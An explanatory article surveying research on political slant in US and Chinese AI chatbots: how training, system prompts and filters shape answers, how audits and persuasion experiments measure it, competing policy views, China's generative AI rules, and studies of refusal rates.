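# How AI models shape what their users think, and how US and Chinese models differ

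## How a model comes to have a point of view

A large language model, or model for short, is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to write answers to questions. A chatbot is a product that a company builds on a model, such as ChatGPT, from the US company OpenAI, or DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name. People ask chatbots about politics and history, and the answers vary by model. One model may decline a question that another answers at length. Two models may describe the same event accurately but leave out different things, or take opposite sides in a border dispute. Researchers call it slant when a model's answers consistently favour one political side or one government.

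Much of the research compares US models with Chinese models, meaning models from companies in the United States and in mainland China, whatever language the user writes in. Researchers study how the models' answers differ and whether those differences change what users think. The two questions need separate evidence.

### One question, followed through a chatbot

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models in English whether China is justified in governing Tibet. The Chinese government holds that Tibet has belonged to China for centuries, while the Tibetan government in exile holds that it was an independent country when Chinese troops entered in 1950. Six models opposed China's position, while DeepSeek, Google's Gemini and a small model from the French company Mistral supported it. Four of the nine reversed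 their answer for at least one rewording of the question.

The text a model learned from is the first influence on such an answer. In pretraining, the model processes a huge collection of documents, mostly web pages and including some text from state media, and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability. If most of the documents that mention Tibet describe it as an occupied country, or most describe it as a Chinese region, the model becomes more likely to produce whichever description is more common, even though nobody entered an opinion about Tibet.

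Most companies keep their training text private, so the best evidence about its political content comes from a few open projects. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the published training text of three models. About 5% of the pretraining documents leaned clearly left or right, with 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The paper also compared the documents' stances on eight policy issues with the models' stances and found a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Most of the models already showed this pattern after pretraining alone. This suggests that training text shapes a model's stances, but a correlation across eight issues in three fairly small models, trained on mostly English text, cannot prove it.

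Next, in post-training, the developer trains the model on example conversations, then has people or other models compare pairs of answers, and adjusts the parameters towards the preferred ones. The model acquires its tone and its pattern of refusals (answers that decline or deflect the question) at this stage. Company policy and law, including China's rules for AI services, also shape the model here. Even when very little of the material is political, that part can lean heavily to one side. Ceron and colleagues classed under 3% of the example conversations for OLMo 3, one of the three models, as political, with about six left-leaning examples for every right-leaning one.

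Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and continue its post-training. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), an audit for the model-testing firm Vals AI, found that some altered versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned less towards Beijing's positions than the originals did, although the lean still showed in places.

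A model's parameters stay fixed once training ends, but its answers can still change. The operator of a chatbot normally puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before whatever the user types. An instruction such as "Present both sides of territorial disputes" would change the Tibet answer without retraining. A statement of fact, with no instruction, can also change an answer. When Ozerov added a line to the system prompt that placed the model inside a company in a particular country, some models gave answers more favourable to China if the country was mainland China than if it was the United States.

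The user's wording also affects which side a model takes. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms reversed the side the model took in 16.9% of pairs for seven open-weight models and in 4.2% for three closed ones. The language of the question has a similar effect. Alali and colleagues found that in disputes involving countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the question was in.

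Many chatbots can also search the web before they answer. The software turns the question into a search query and adds passages from some of the results to the model's input. An answer about Tibet then depends partly on which sites the search engine covers and which it ranks highest that day. Training still affects how the model interprets the passages.

Last, a separate program may filter the user's questions or the model's answers, using a list of terms or a small model of its own. It can block a question, delete an answer the user has already begun to read, or replace an answer, such as a full reply about Tibet, with a stock sentence.

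Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets the results of pretraining and post-training without the company's system prompt, search tool or filter. Researchers often study models in a similar form. Alali and colleagues ran two of their nine models on their own computers and reached the others through the companies' programming interfaces for software developers. Such results describe something closer to the bare model than to the phone app, and the two can behave differently.

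### Declining, framing and taking sides

An answer can favour one side in several ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose police broke up a march, forty people were hurt, and a user asks a chatbot whether the police used too much force.

The chatbot might reply that it cannot discuss the subject and offer to help with something else. That is a moderation choice about whether to answer at all.

Or the chatbot might answer that "police cleared the square after some marchers threw bottles, and forty people were hurt". Another chatbot might write that "forty people were hurt when police charged a march of several thousand". Both sentences could pass a fact-check, but they differ in framing, which is the choice of facts, words and emphasis.

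Or the chatbot might write that yes, the force was excessive. That is a position, a side in the dispute.

The distinction matters because a test for one of these can miss the others. Counting refusals, for example, won't detect bias in a model that answers every question with the government's version of events. In Ozerov's audit, DeepSeek's latest model refused often, but other recent Chinese models rarely did, and their lean showed in what they wrote. Refusals are also hard to score. Ozerov rates answers from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable), and readers can choose to count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or exclude it. A model's score can depend on that choice, and silence about a massacre could be considered either neutral or helpful to a government that prefers silence.

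### Measuring answers and measuring people

An audit puts the same questions to several models and scores the answers. The one by Alali and colleagues is a typical example. They chose 24 disputed issues, wrote three versions of each question, and asked in five ways, such as with an opposing argument attached or in another language. This produced 3,117 answers, too many to read comfortably, so one model labelled the side each answer took and a second checked the labels, a practice called LLM-as-judge. People then checked 60 randomly chosen labels and found 58 correct. This is some evidence that the labels are reliable, but with so small a sample the true error rate could be as high as about 11%, and both judging models were also among the nine being tested.

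The answer format matters as much as the scoring. Many audits use multiple-choice questionnaires because letters are easy to count. But a model that may reply only A, B, C or D cannot decline, qualify its answer or object to the question's framing. Its choice can also reflect non-political factors, such as a tendency to pick the first option.

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight models under 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other conditions. The test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic left–right scale and a libertarian–authoritarian scale. Most models landed on the libertarian left on average, but their scores changed with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. Scores also changed when the models wrote out their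 reasoning in free text before choosing an option. The researchers also note that a model can look moderate because it answers at random or always takes the first option, since either habit produces a score at the exact centre when the order of the options is varied and the results are averaged.

Ozerov found the same problem after starting with free answers. Requiring yes-or-no replies to the same questions changed the results, sometimes substantially, and the models' written reasoning referred to the expected response far more often. Free answers are harder to score, but they are closer to what users read, so they deserve more weight where the two kinds of result conflict.

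Researchers measure a model's effect on readers separately, with randomised experiments. They randomly assign some people to discuss an issue with a model and others to do something else, then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance comes from the conversation.

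Results often come as Cohen's d, the difference between the two group averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. Say that people rate their support for a new tax from 0 to 100. Those who talked with the chatbot average 54, those who did not average 50, and the standard deviation is 20:

d = (54 − 50) / 20 = 0.2

Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small. The two groups overlap almost completely. If we pick one person at random from each, the one who used the chatbot will show more support about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. If people's views had been closer together to begin with, with a standard deviation of 8, the same four-point difference would give a d of 0.5. Certainty depends on the number of people, which d does not reflect. A d of 0.2 could easily be chance with a hundred people in each group, but almost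 certainly isn't with a thousand in each.

Slanted answers do not necessarily change what users think, because people may disbelieve an answer, forget it or already know better. In experiments reported in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), using a chatbot raised people's political knowledge about as much as searching the web did, and prompting the model to be persuasive did not change that. Someone who had read only the persuasive model's answers might well have expected a different result. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues suggest that models that echo their users could deepen political divisions, but state that they did not test effects on users.

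The reverse inference, from a model's power to persuade to its default bias, also fails. An experimenter can write a slant into the system prompt and measure how much people's views change, but the result only shows what happens when a model pushes in a chosen direction. Only an audit of the chatbots people use can show whether they push that way by default, which would be latent bias.

### How many people ask

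Chatbots' effect on public opinion depends on how many people use them for news, as well as on how much they influence each user. For now, a small but growing minority uses them this way. The widest survey comes from the Reuters Institute (2026), a centre for the study of journalism at the University of Oxford, for which the polling company YouGov questioned almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. The institute's chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 10% use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news.

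Among people who get news from chatbots, the most common use is asking a follow-up question, which 42% do, and a third ask the chatbot to judge whether a news source is reliable. These requests call for interpretation, which leaves more room for framing than a list of headlines does.

Surveys differ on whether more Americans are getting news from chatbots. Press Gazette, a trade publication, notes that the Reuters Institute's data show no rise in the United States or Britain. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never did. Both could be right, because the Reuters Institute counts weekly use and Pew counts anyone who answers "sometimes" or "often".

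Fewer people use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults were doing so in October 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. The news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that 76% of this group wanted to know where candidates stood and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That 40% is about 3% of all adults, and the figure is based on only 427 respondents.

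Many more people read a model's writing without opening a chatbot, because search engines now show AI summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of US adults come across these summaries at least sometimes. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Pew survey from February 2026, found that about half of adults used chatbots for any purpose and that six in ten said they read the summaries.

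## Three views of what AI models do to public opinion

Most arguments about how chatbots affect public opinion fall under three views. The censorship view is that models built under state censorship spread that state's account of the world to users in other countries. The supplier view is that every model, including US ones, reflects its makers and the text it learned from, so the danger lies in relying on a few foreign or corporate suppliers. The modest-effects view is that chatbots do influence people, but not by much and mostly through facts and arguments, and that they can leave people better informed.

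### The censorship view

In April 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, wrote to the home-rental company Airbnb about its use of Alibaba's Qwen for customer service (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). They point out that Alibaba must comply with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require a model's output to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid output that would "subvert state power" or "undermine national unity". They conclude that US developers who build on such models "may be unwittingly laundering Chinese government information controls".

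Ito and Takaguchi (2025) point out in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* that the rules cover only services that companies offer to the public inside China, so they don't protect or restrict users abroad. The rules still affect those users, mainly for commercial reasons. A developer must register a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the Communist Party body that regulates the internet, before the Chinese public may use it, and training a second large model for foreigners would be expensive. Colville, Yang and colleagues write in *Guided Intelligence* that most of the models Chinese authorities promote abroad are the registered ones or altered versions of them.

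Colville and colleagues make the fullest case for the censorship view. They wrote for the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which works against foreign influence campaigns, paid for the research but left the conclusions to them. Their central claim is that outsiders focus on refusals and overlook another part of Chinese policy. The Party calls it public opinion guidance, and it means choosing what people are told as well as what they are not. Most tests of DeepSeek in early 2025 asked about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and recorded a refusal, and some developers then released "uncensored" versions that would answer. Guidance can appear in a model's answers as slogans and blunt statements of Beijing's position, which are easy to spot. It can also appear as an answer that plays down criticism or puts an approved source first.

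One of their examples shows how hard it is to notice the quieter form. They asked the online version of Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. In six separate attempts, its top recommendation was a study tour of southern Xinjiang. One of the universities involved has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on publicity aimed at foreigners. Each answer also listed an international programme, so the list would have looked ordinary to a user.

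Others who hold this view stress how widely such answers spread. Arnaud Froger, who heads the investigation desk at the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders, calls Chinese models "a state‑of‑the‑art instrument for tight control over information". Froger was speaking mainly about people in China, but Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* also reports that questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same answers as questions in Mandarin. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European think tank CEIAS, describes tests in which Chinese models sometimes recited China's official positions when asked about minorities or opposition parties in other countries. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service warned in February 2026 that, on matters of Estonian security, DeepSeek "conceals key information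 and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers", as quoted in Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*.

The US government has adopted the view as policy. Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies* quotes a State Department spokesperson who told CNBC that Chinese models are designed to spread Beijing's narratives, silence dissent and "reflect CCP [Chinese Communist Party] ideology and values". The State and Commerce Departments have also worked together to score Chinese models on how closely their answers follow the Party line, according to a memo obtained by Reuters and described in The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that China's embassy in London called the State Department's description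 baseless and malicious.

How much this matters abroad depends on how many people there use Chinese models. When it announced the chairmen's investigation, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) cited estimates that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1% in late 2024 to 30% by the end of 2025. Colville and colleagues report that Qwen was the base for 39% of the altered models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in the first half of 2025. The licences often don't require developers to disclose the underlying model, so users may not know that they are reading a Chinese model's output. But much of this adoption is for uses unrelated to politics, such as customer service, where subjects like Taiwan rarely come up. Airbnb said that its AI ran overwhelmingly on US models.

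This view also depends on the slant surviving when someone else adapts the model. Ito and Takaguchi tested four models that Japanese companies had made from Qwen. These models declined or hedged on sensitive questions far less often than Chinese originals did, but about twice as often as Western models. The researchers suggest that this could be a form of "ideological export". Because they asked their questions in Chinese, the result is only indirect evidence about what Japanese users see.

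Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports a contrary result. CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained a new model on text from a DeepSeek model, a technique called distillation, and compared the two on 152 pairs of questions. The new model did not pick up the censorship. Albergotti takes this as a sign that the spread of Chinese models is less dangerous than officials believe. But CTGT tested only one pair of models, and distillation does not copy the original model's parameters. Companies that start from the Chinese parameters, as the Japanese ones did, may inherit more of the censorship. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none entirely free of guidance.

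The argument is least certain in its last step, from what a model writes to what people believe. Albergotti reports, from a conversation with CTGT's chief executive, that officials fear large-scale use could "eventually shape society to hew to Beijing's worldview". Nobody quoted in support of the censorship view backs this up with an experiment on readers. Colville and colleagues acknowledge that "it is hard to tell how users will react" to a mixture of facts and propaganda. Some may accept both, and others may reject both as lies. Rejecting both would be a failure for Beijing, but it would still leave people knowing less.

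### The supplier view

Holders of the supplier view accept most of what the censorship view says about Chinese models but deny that the problem is specific to them. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues for the supplier view in *How AI learned to love the Chinese Communist Party*, an essay in the British magazine Prospect about a study of state media in training text. He notes that US models such as ChatGPT and Claude also gave answers favourable to the Chinese government, especially when the question was in Chinese. They did so without instruction from a censor, because Chinese state media had published so much text that it outweighed other Chinese-language sources in the training data. Hannah Waight, one of the study's lead authors, objects to the idea that AI "learns from the internet in some neutral way". Institutions that can influence the press also influence what a model learns.

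If that is right, a model acquires an outlook even when its developer wants it to have none, and the developer's choices in post-training add to it. Only a handful of companies train the leading models, mostly in the United States and China, so people elsewhere get answers from models whose outlook they did not choose and cannot easily inspect. On this argument, the danger is dependence on these few suppliers, and removing one country's models would only make people more dependent on the rest.

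This reasoning appeals to people who otherwise disagree about most things. Singapore's digital minister, quoted by Colville and colleagues, has said that Western models trained mainly on English "will perhaps not meet the requirements of Singapore" and its neighbours. Zetrix, a Malaysian company that runs government services online, advertises its chatbot NurAI as an alternative to Western and Chinese models, which it says "often lack alignment with Islamic values". US conservatives similarly argue that a few American technology firms have given their models a liberal slant. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that meet a standard of ideological neutrality.

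Chinese advocates present their country's models as the remedy for US dominance. In December 2024 a journalism professor at Fudan University in Shanghai urged China to consider how AI could offer "an alternative narrative that is different from 'Western-centrism'", with answers tailored to different foreign audiences. In *Westliche Kritik hält Chinas KI-Aufstieg nicht auf* ("Western criticism will not stop China's AI rise"), published on a Chinese state news portal, 任 (2026) argues that US technology giants used their head start to shape the world market, with high licence fees and closed products that poorer countries could not afford. 任 also argues that Western warnings about Chinese models are an attempt to protect Western suppliers. This argument about prices and market power does not settle whether Chinese models have a slant, since a warning can serve a commercial interest and still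 be accurate.

Some of these statements can also be used to support the censorship view. Liu Qingfeng, the chairman of the Chinese AI company iFLYTEK, wants to give the world "a second option" to ChatGPT. Liu says that if China helps more countries build large models, "its influence will quickly increase". The Fudan professor argued for an alternative narrative in a journal that the Party's Propaganda Department oversees. Both want more choice of suppliers and expect it to benefit China.

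People who hold the supplier view usually propose AI sovereignty, which means that a country controls the models its people and institutions depend on. Few countries can afford to train a leading model from scratch, so many start from an open-weight one. Saif Khan, a former adviser on technology to the US commerce secretary, expects the growing calls for sovereignty to lead much of the world to "prefer Chinese open-weight models", at least at the margin, as Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports. A government that has downloaded Qwen can run it on its own computers without worrying that Alibaba will raise the price, read the questions or withdraw the service. The Trump administration is recruiting allies for American AI instead, and 35 countries had signed its declaration by June 2026. On the supplier view, these countries would be replacing dependence on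 one foreign supplier with dependence on another.

But controlling the computers is separate from controlling the answers. Zetrix built NurAI on a DeepSeek model, with help from DeepSeek's engineers. When Colville and colleagues asked it in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", the answer was balanced, but when they mistyped "its" as "it's", the answer was that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. Zetrix had changed the model's answer to the expected question, but the stray apostrophe brought back the original one.

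A national model can also slant its answers in favor of the national government. Colville and colleagues describe Indian chatbots, built on DeepSeek, that refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. They also asked a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen about abuses in prisons that the Emirates ran in Yemen. Its English answer gave the facts, but its Arabic answer described the same information as unreliable. Someone who holds the supplier view might reply that citizens can at least hold their own government to account, but they can do so only where they can find out what it has done. The argument supports having many independent suppliers more strongly than it supports giving each country its own.

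### The modest-effects view

Researchers who run experiments on people tend to ask first whether anyone's beliefs changed, and only then whether the model's slant was the reason. An audit alone therefore does not persuade them that a model does harm.

On this view, what people learn from chatbots should be compared with what they would otherwise have learned. People who don't ask a chatbot about a policy will mostly search the web, watch television, ask a friend or not bother, and each of these has its own errors and slants. Luettgau and colleagues compared chatbots with web search and found them about equal. Supporters of this view also argue that if chatbots influence people mainly by giving them facts and reasons, much of that influence is the ordinary effect of learning something, and a change of mind doesn't prove manipulation.

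That still leaves the problem of telling good influence from bad. DeliberationBench, a test of how chatbots affect their users' views, proposes a standard borrowed from deliberative polls. Organisers of these polls survey a cross-section of the public, give them balanced briefing papers and time to discuss the issue with one another and with experts, and then survey them again. The change between the two surveys estimates how people's views shift when they have good information and time to think. DeliberationBench counts it as a good sign if talking to a chatbot moves people in the same direction, and it describes its own results as broadly encouraging. The standard spares researchers from having to decide which policy is correct, but it depends on the briefing papers being fair and covers only issues on which someone has held such a poll.

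A small effect on each person can still add up if it reaches enough people. Suppose that chatbots shift the views of those who use them for news by four points on a 100-point scale. If 10% of the public uses them this way, as in the Reuters Institute's survey, the public's average view would move by 0.4 points, too little for most polls to detect. If the AI summaries in search results, which about six in ten Americans say they read, had the same effect, the average would move by 2.4 points. The second figure is probably too high, since people spend much less time reading a summary than having a conversation. It also depends on all the summaries leaning the same way, which is more likely if a few companies write them all. People who hold the modest-effects view therefore have some reason to care how many suppliers there are.

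The view is weaker when the model leaves out information. Readers can't learn a fact the model omits, and a knowledge test will miss the gap unless the researchers thought to ask about it. For example, a user who took the advice in Kimi's answer about Uyghur culture would have learned, correctly, that a study tour exists, but might have been misled about who runs such programmes and why. Knowledge scores could rise while people's overall understanding got worse. Results from chatbots that answer openly also can't show what happens when a chatbot declines or deflects questions on the subject being studied.

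### Where the views fit together

All three views could be true at once. A Chinese model might repeat Beijing's account of Xinjiang because the law requires it, a US model might repeat parts of the same account because its training text included a lot of Chinese state media, and readers of both might change their minds only slightly.

The second possibility brings the censorship and supplier views closest together. The American Security Project found signs of bias towards Party viewpoints in five popular chatbots, and suggested that Beijing's efforts to spread its narratives online may be the cause (*ASP Report on CCP Propaganda in U.S. AI Responses Featured in Politico*). Fortune (2026) reports that, in most comparisons, two Claude models and two GPT models gave answers more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. These findings add to the evidence for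 the censorship view that a state can spread its account abroad. But they also mean that avoiding Chinese models would not be enough to keep that account out, contrary to what the supplier view would suggest.

Officials sometimes use one view's language to defend another. When the US government published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Lutnick meant Chinese AI, but a minister in Jakarta or Paris could say the same about ChatGPT.

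People with different views also agree on some remedies. Colville and colleagues want European law to make companies disclose which model a product runs on. *Underreported China*, which is highly critical of Beijing, calls for regular independent audits of all influential models, wherever they come from. Someone who holds the supplier view would want both measures, and someone who holds the modest-effects view could accept them and also ask for experiments on users.

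The sharpest disagreement is over whether a slant that a government enforces is worse than one that arises from training text and company policy. The best argument that it is worse is that an enforced slant is harder to correct. If critics show that a US model repeats propaganda about Tiananmen, its developer is free to fix the problem and has a commercial reason to do so. A Chinese developer that made the same correction could lose the right to offer the model at home. This difference seems real, and supporters of the supplier view can't fully answer it. They can reply that freedom to correct an error helps only when someone notices it, and that a company in California is less likely to notice a bad answer in Malay than one in English.

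Much of the rest depends on evidence. The views lead to different expectations about what audits and experiments should find:

| Question | Censorship view | Supplier view | Modest-effects view |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far do the models' answers differ? | Sharply, on subjects that the Chinese state controls | On many subjects, with US models showing slants of their own | More than their users' beliefs do |
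| Where do the differences come from? | Chinese law and companies' compliance with it | Training text and developers' choices in every country | No firm expectation |
| Does slant change beliefs? | Yes, towards the state's account | Yes, towards the supplier's outlook | Somewhat, mostly through facts and arguments |
| Do users notice and resist? | Seldom, because guidance is subtle and the model's origin is often hidden | Seldom, if most chatbots share the same outlook | Often, because people have other sources and prior views |
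| How far does the influence reach? | Widely, through products built on Chinese models | Widely, because a few suppliers serve most countries | Less far than adoption figures suggest |
| Can a model be neutral? | Much more nearly so without state control | No, so people need a choice of models | Perhaps not, but it can still inform people |

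## What models decline to say

Chinese and US chatbots both decline some political questions, but for different reasons. The Chinese government lists kinds of content that public chatbots must not produce, checks services before launch and can suspend those that break the rules. In the United States, companies mostly decide for themselves which political questions their chatbots avoid.

### What the Chinese rules require

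The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven government bodies issued in July and which took effect in August. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, harms "the nation's image" or undermines "national unity and social stability". The same sentence bans this political speech alongside obscenity, the promotion of terrorism and false information, which many other countries also restrict.

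The article names no events or people, so companies have to work out that a question about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre is dangerous but one about the 1911 revolution is not. Another clause requires companies to make answers more accurate, but it doesn't specify what to do when the accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

Article 17 requires companies to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before launching any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". In practice, this includes chatbots for the general public. According to *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by lawyers at the Chinese firm Fangda Partners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a generative AI product needs two filings, one with the CAC's national office and one with its provincial office.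 An app built on a model that has already completed this process needs only a local registration.

The register has grown quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, counts 64 services filed in 2023 and 238 in 2024. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025. By the end of October 2026, the register listed 1,245 services and 955 apps built on filed models, according to a notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In the notice, the agency also tells services to display the name and filing number of the model they use. Users in China can therefore find out which model is answering them, while users of Chinese models abroad often cannot.

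A company's duties continue after launch. If the authorities consider a chatbot's account of the Tiananmen killings illegal, Article 14 requires the company to stop or remove the answer, correct the model, for instance by retraining it, and report the matter to them. If the company finds that a user is breaking the law through the chatbot, it must also act against the user and keep records. Article 19 lets inspectors require the company to explain where its training data came from and how workers labelled it. Penalties under Article 21 range from a warning to suspension of the service, with prosecution if the conduct is a crime.

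### From a list of banned content to a working filter

These rules are too broad for an engineer to build from. A national standard that took effect in November 2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), gives more detail and supports the filing process. It divides unacceptable content into 31 types of risk. Eight are violations of socialist core values, such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and the others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial misconduct.

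The standard applies to each stage of building and running a chatbot. Before collecting text from a source, a company must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. It must then filter all the remaining text. During training, the company must treat the safety of the model's answers as one of the main measures of quality. At least 90% of the finished model's answers to a set of test questions must be free of all 31 risks. Once the chatbot is running, the company must screen what users type, with keywords or other tools, and suspend service to people who repeatedly enter banned material.

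An appendix on testing calls for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with 200 or more for each of the eight core-values risks. The appendix is labelled "for reference", so the library is not strictly compulsory. An earlier safety document listed the library under "Other Requirements", in a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies still have good reason to build one if they want their filings to go smoothly. CSET's editors question how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and often release new models.

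Under the appendix, a company should write at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse and at least 500 that it ought to answer. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The questions it ought to answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot that declined everything about Chinese politics would fail. Its answers must also be free of the 31 risks, which pushes developers towards providing approved content instead of refusing.

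*Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, suggests that filed models probably have two layers of control, training towards acceptable answers and a keyword filter. The filter can block a harmless question because it contains a listed name, while the training can fail when a question is worded unusually.

### How the regulator enforces the rules

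The Chinese state has long made internet companies do most of its censoring. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe the AI rules as an extension of that system, in which companies police their own products under CAC supervision. The Carnegie Endowment reports that special CAC teams have audited models, focusing strongly on whether they respond "appropriately" to politically sensitive questions. One published safety assessment, described in The Diplomat (2025), grouped such questions under the country's political direction, core values, territorial sovereignty, important historical issues and religion.

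The CAC also runs campaigns. During one in 2025, the company Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content", according to an official account that Pan and Xu quote. Another began in April 2026, and by September the authorities had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts, according to People's Daily Online's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The companies behind four leading chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen, tightened their checks on training text and answers. This campaign's stated targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to children. Political criticism wasn't among them, but Chinese officials could label it "false information", and the totals don't show how much of the removed material was political.

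New events test the controls on a model's answers because the model cannot have learned about those events in training. After unrest in the city of Jiangyou, the China Media Project asked recent Chinese models about it and found controls on what they would tell users.

Even so, the regulator seems to accept some failures, since the standard allows up to 10% of test answers to be unsafe. The Carnegie Endowment suggests this may be because a stray remark about Taiwan is less threatening in a chatbot's answer to one person than in a social media post that can reach millions.

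The 2023 framework is still in place, and in its November notice the CAC still cited the Interim Measures as the basis for its filings. But the government added to the framework in 2026. A revised Cybersecurity Law took effect in January, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI review by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. It is one of the laws that set the penalties for breaking the Interim Measures. Since July, companies have had to assess the safety of chatbots that imitate human companions and report to provincial regulators before launch. They must repeat both steps on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

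### How often the models refused

Pan and Xu's 2026 study in the journal PNAS Nexus is the most detailed measurement of refusals. The two political scientists asked four Chinese and five US models 145 questions about China. They took the subjects from events censored on Chinese social media, reports by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. All the questions have the same plain form, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu".

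The researchers asked each question in 100 separate conversations, in random order, because a model can give different answers to the same question. They held fewer conversations with Baidu's Ernie Bot and asked it no questions in English. They counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", which matched human judgement more than 90% of the time.

The table gives results for questions in Chinese, calculated from the paper and its supplement and averaged over the settings the researchers tried. Length is in Chinese characters. Llama 2 is a model from Meta, and other developers altered the "uncensored" version to make it refuse less.

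| Model | Year | Country | Refused | Average length | Wholly inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | China | 60% | 172 | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | China | 36% | 272 | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | China | 32% | 182 | 18% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | China | 10% | 422 | 9% |
| Llama 2 uncensored | 2023 | US | 2.8% | 319 | not scored |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | US | 2% | 382 | 10% |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | US | 1.3% | 315 | not scored |
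| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | US | 0% | 516 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | US | 0% | 981 | 8% |

Every Chinese model refused more often than every US model, and three of the four refused at least ten times as often as the US model that refused most. BaiChuan most often refused questions about democracy movements, followed by ethnic issues and protests, and the other Chinese models were similar. All four seldom refused questions about Chinese leaders, government policies or historical disasters such as the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. The Chinese government publishes its own account of those subjects, so a model has something acceptable to repeat, but the government has no such account of many dissidents and local protests, and censors try to remove all mention of them.

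The evidence on length is weaker. Chinese models gave shorter answers on average, partly because refusals are short. Pan and Xu recalculated the averages without refusals and still found a difference, but most of it came from one US model, GPT-4o, whose answers averaged more than 960 characters. The other US models averaged about 320 to 520 characters and the Chinese models about 240 to 450, so the ranges overlap.

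An answer counted as wholly inaccurate if it missed the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to mention that she was a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her. DeepSeek and Ernie Bot did much worse than the US models on this measure, while BaiChuan and ChatGLM did about as well. BaiChuan's inaccuracy figure may be low partly because it seldom answered. The scoring matched human judgement only 83% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

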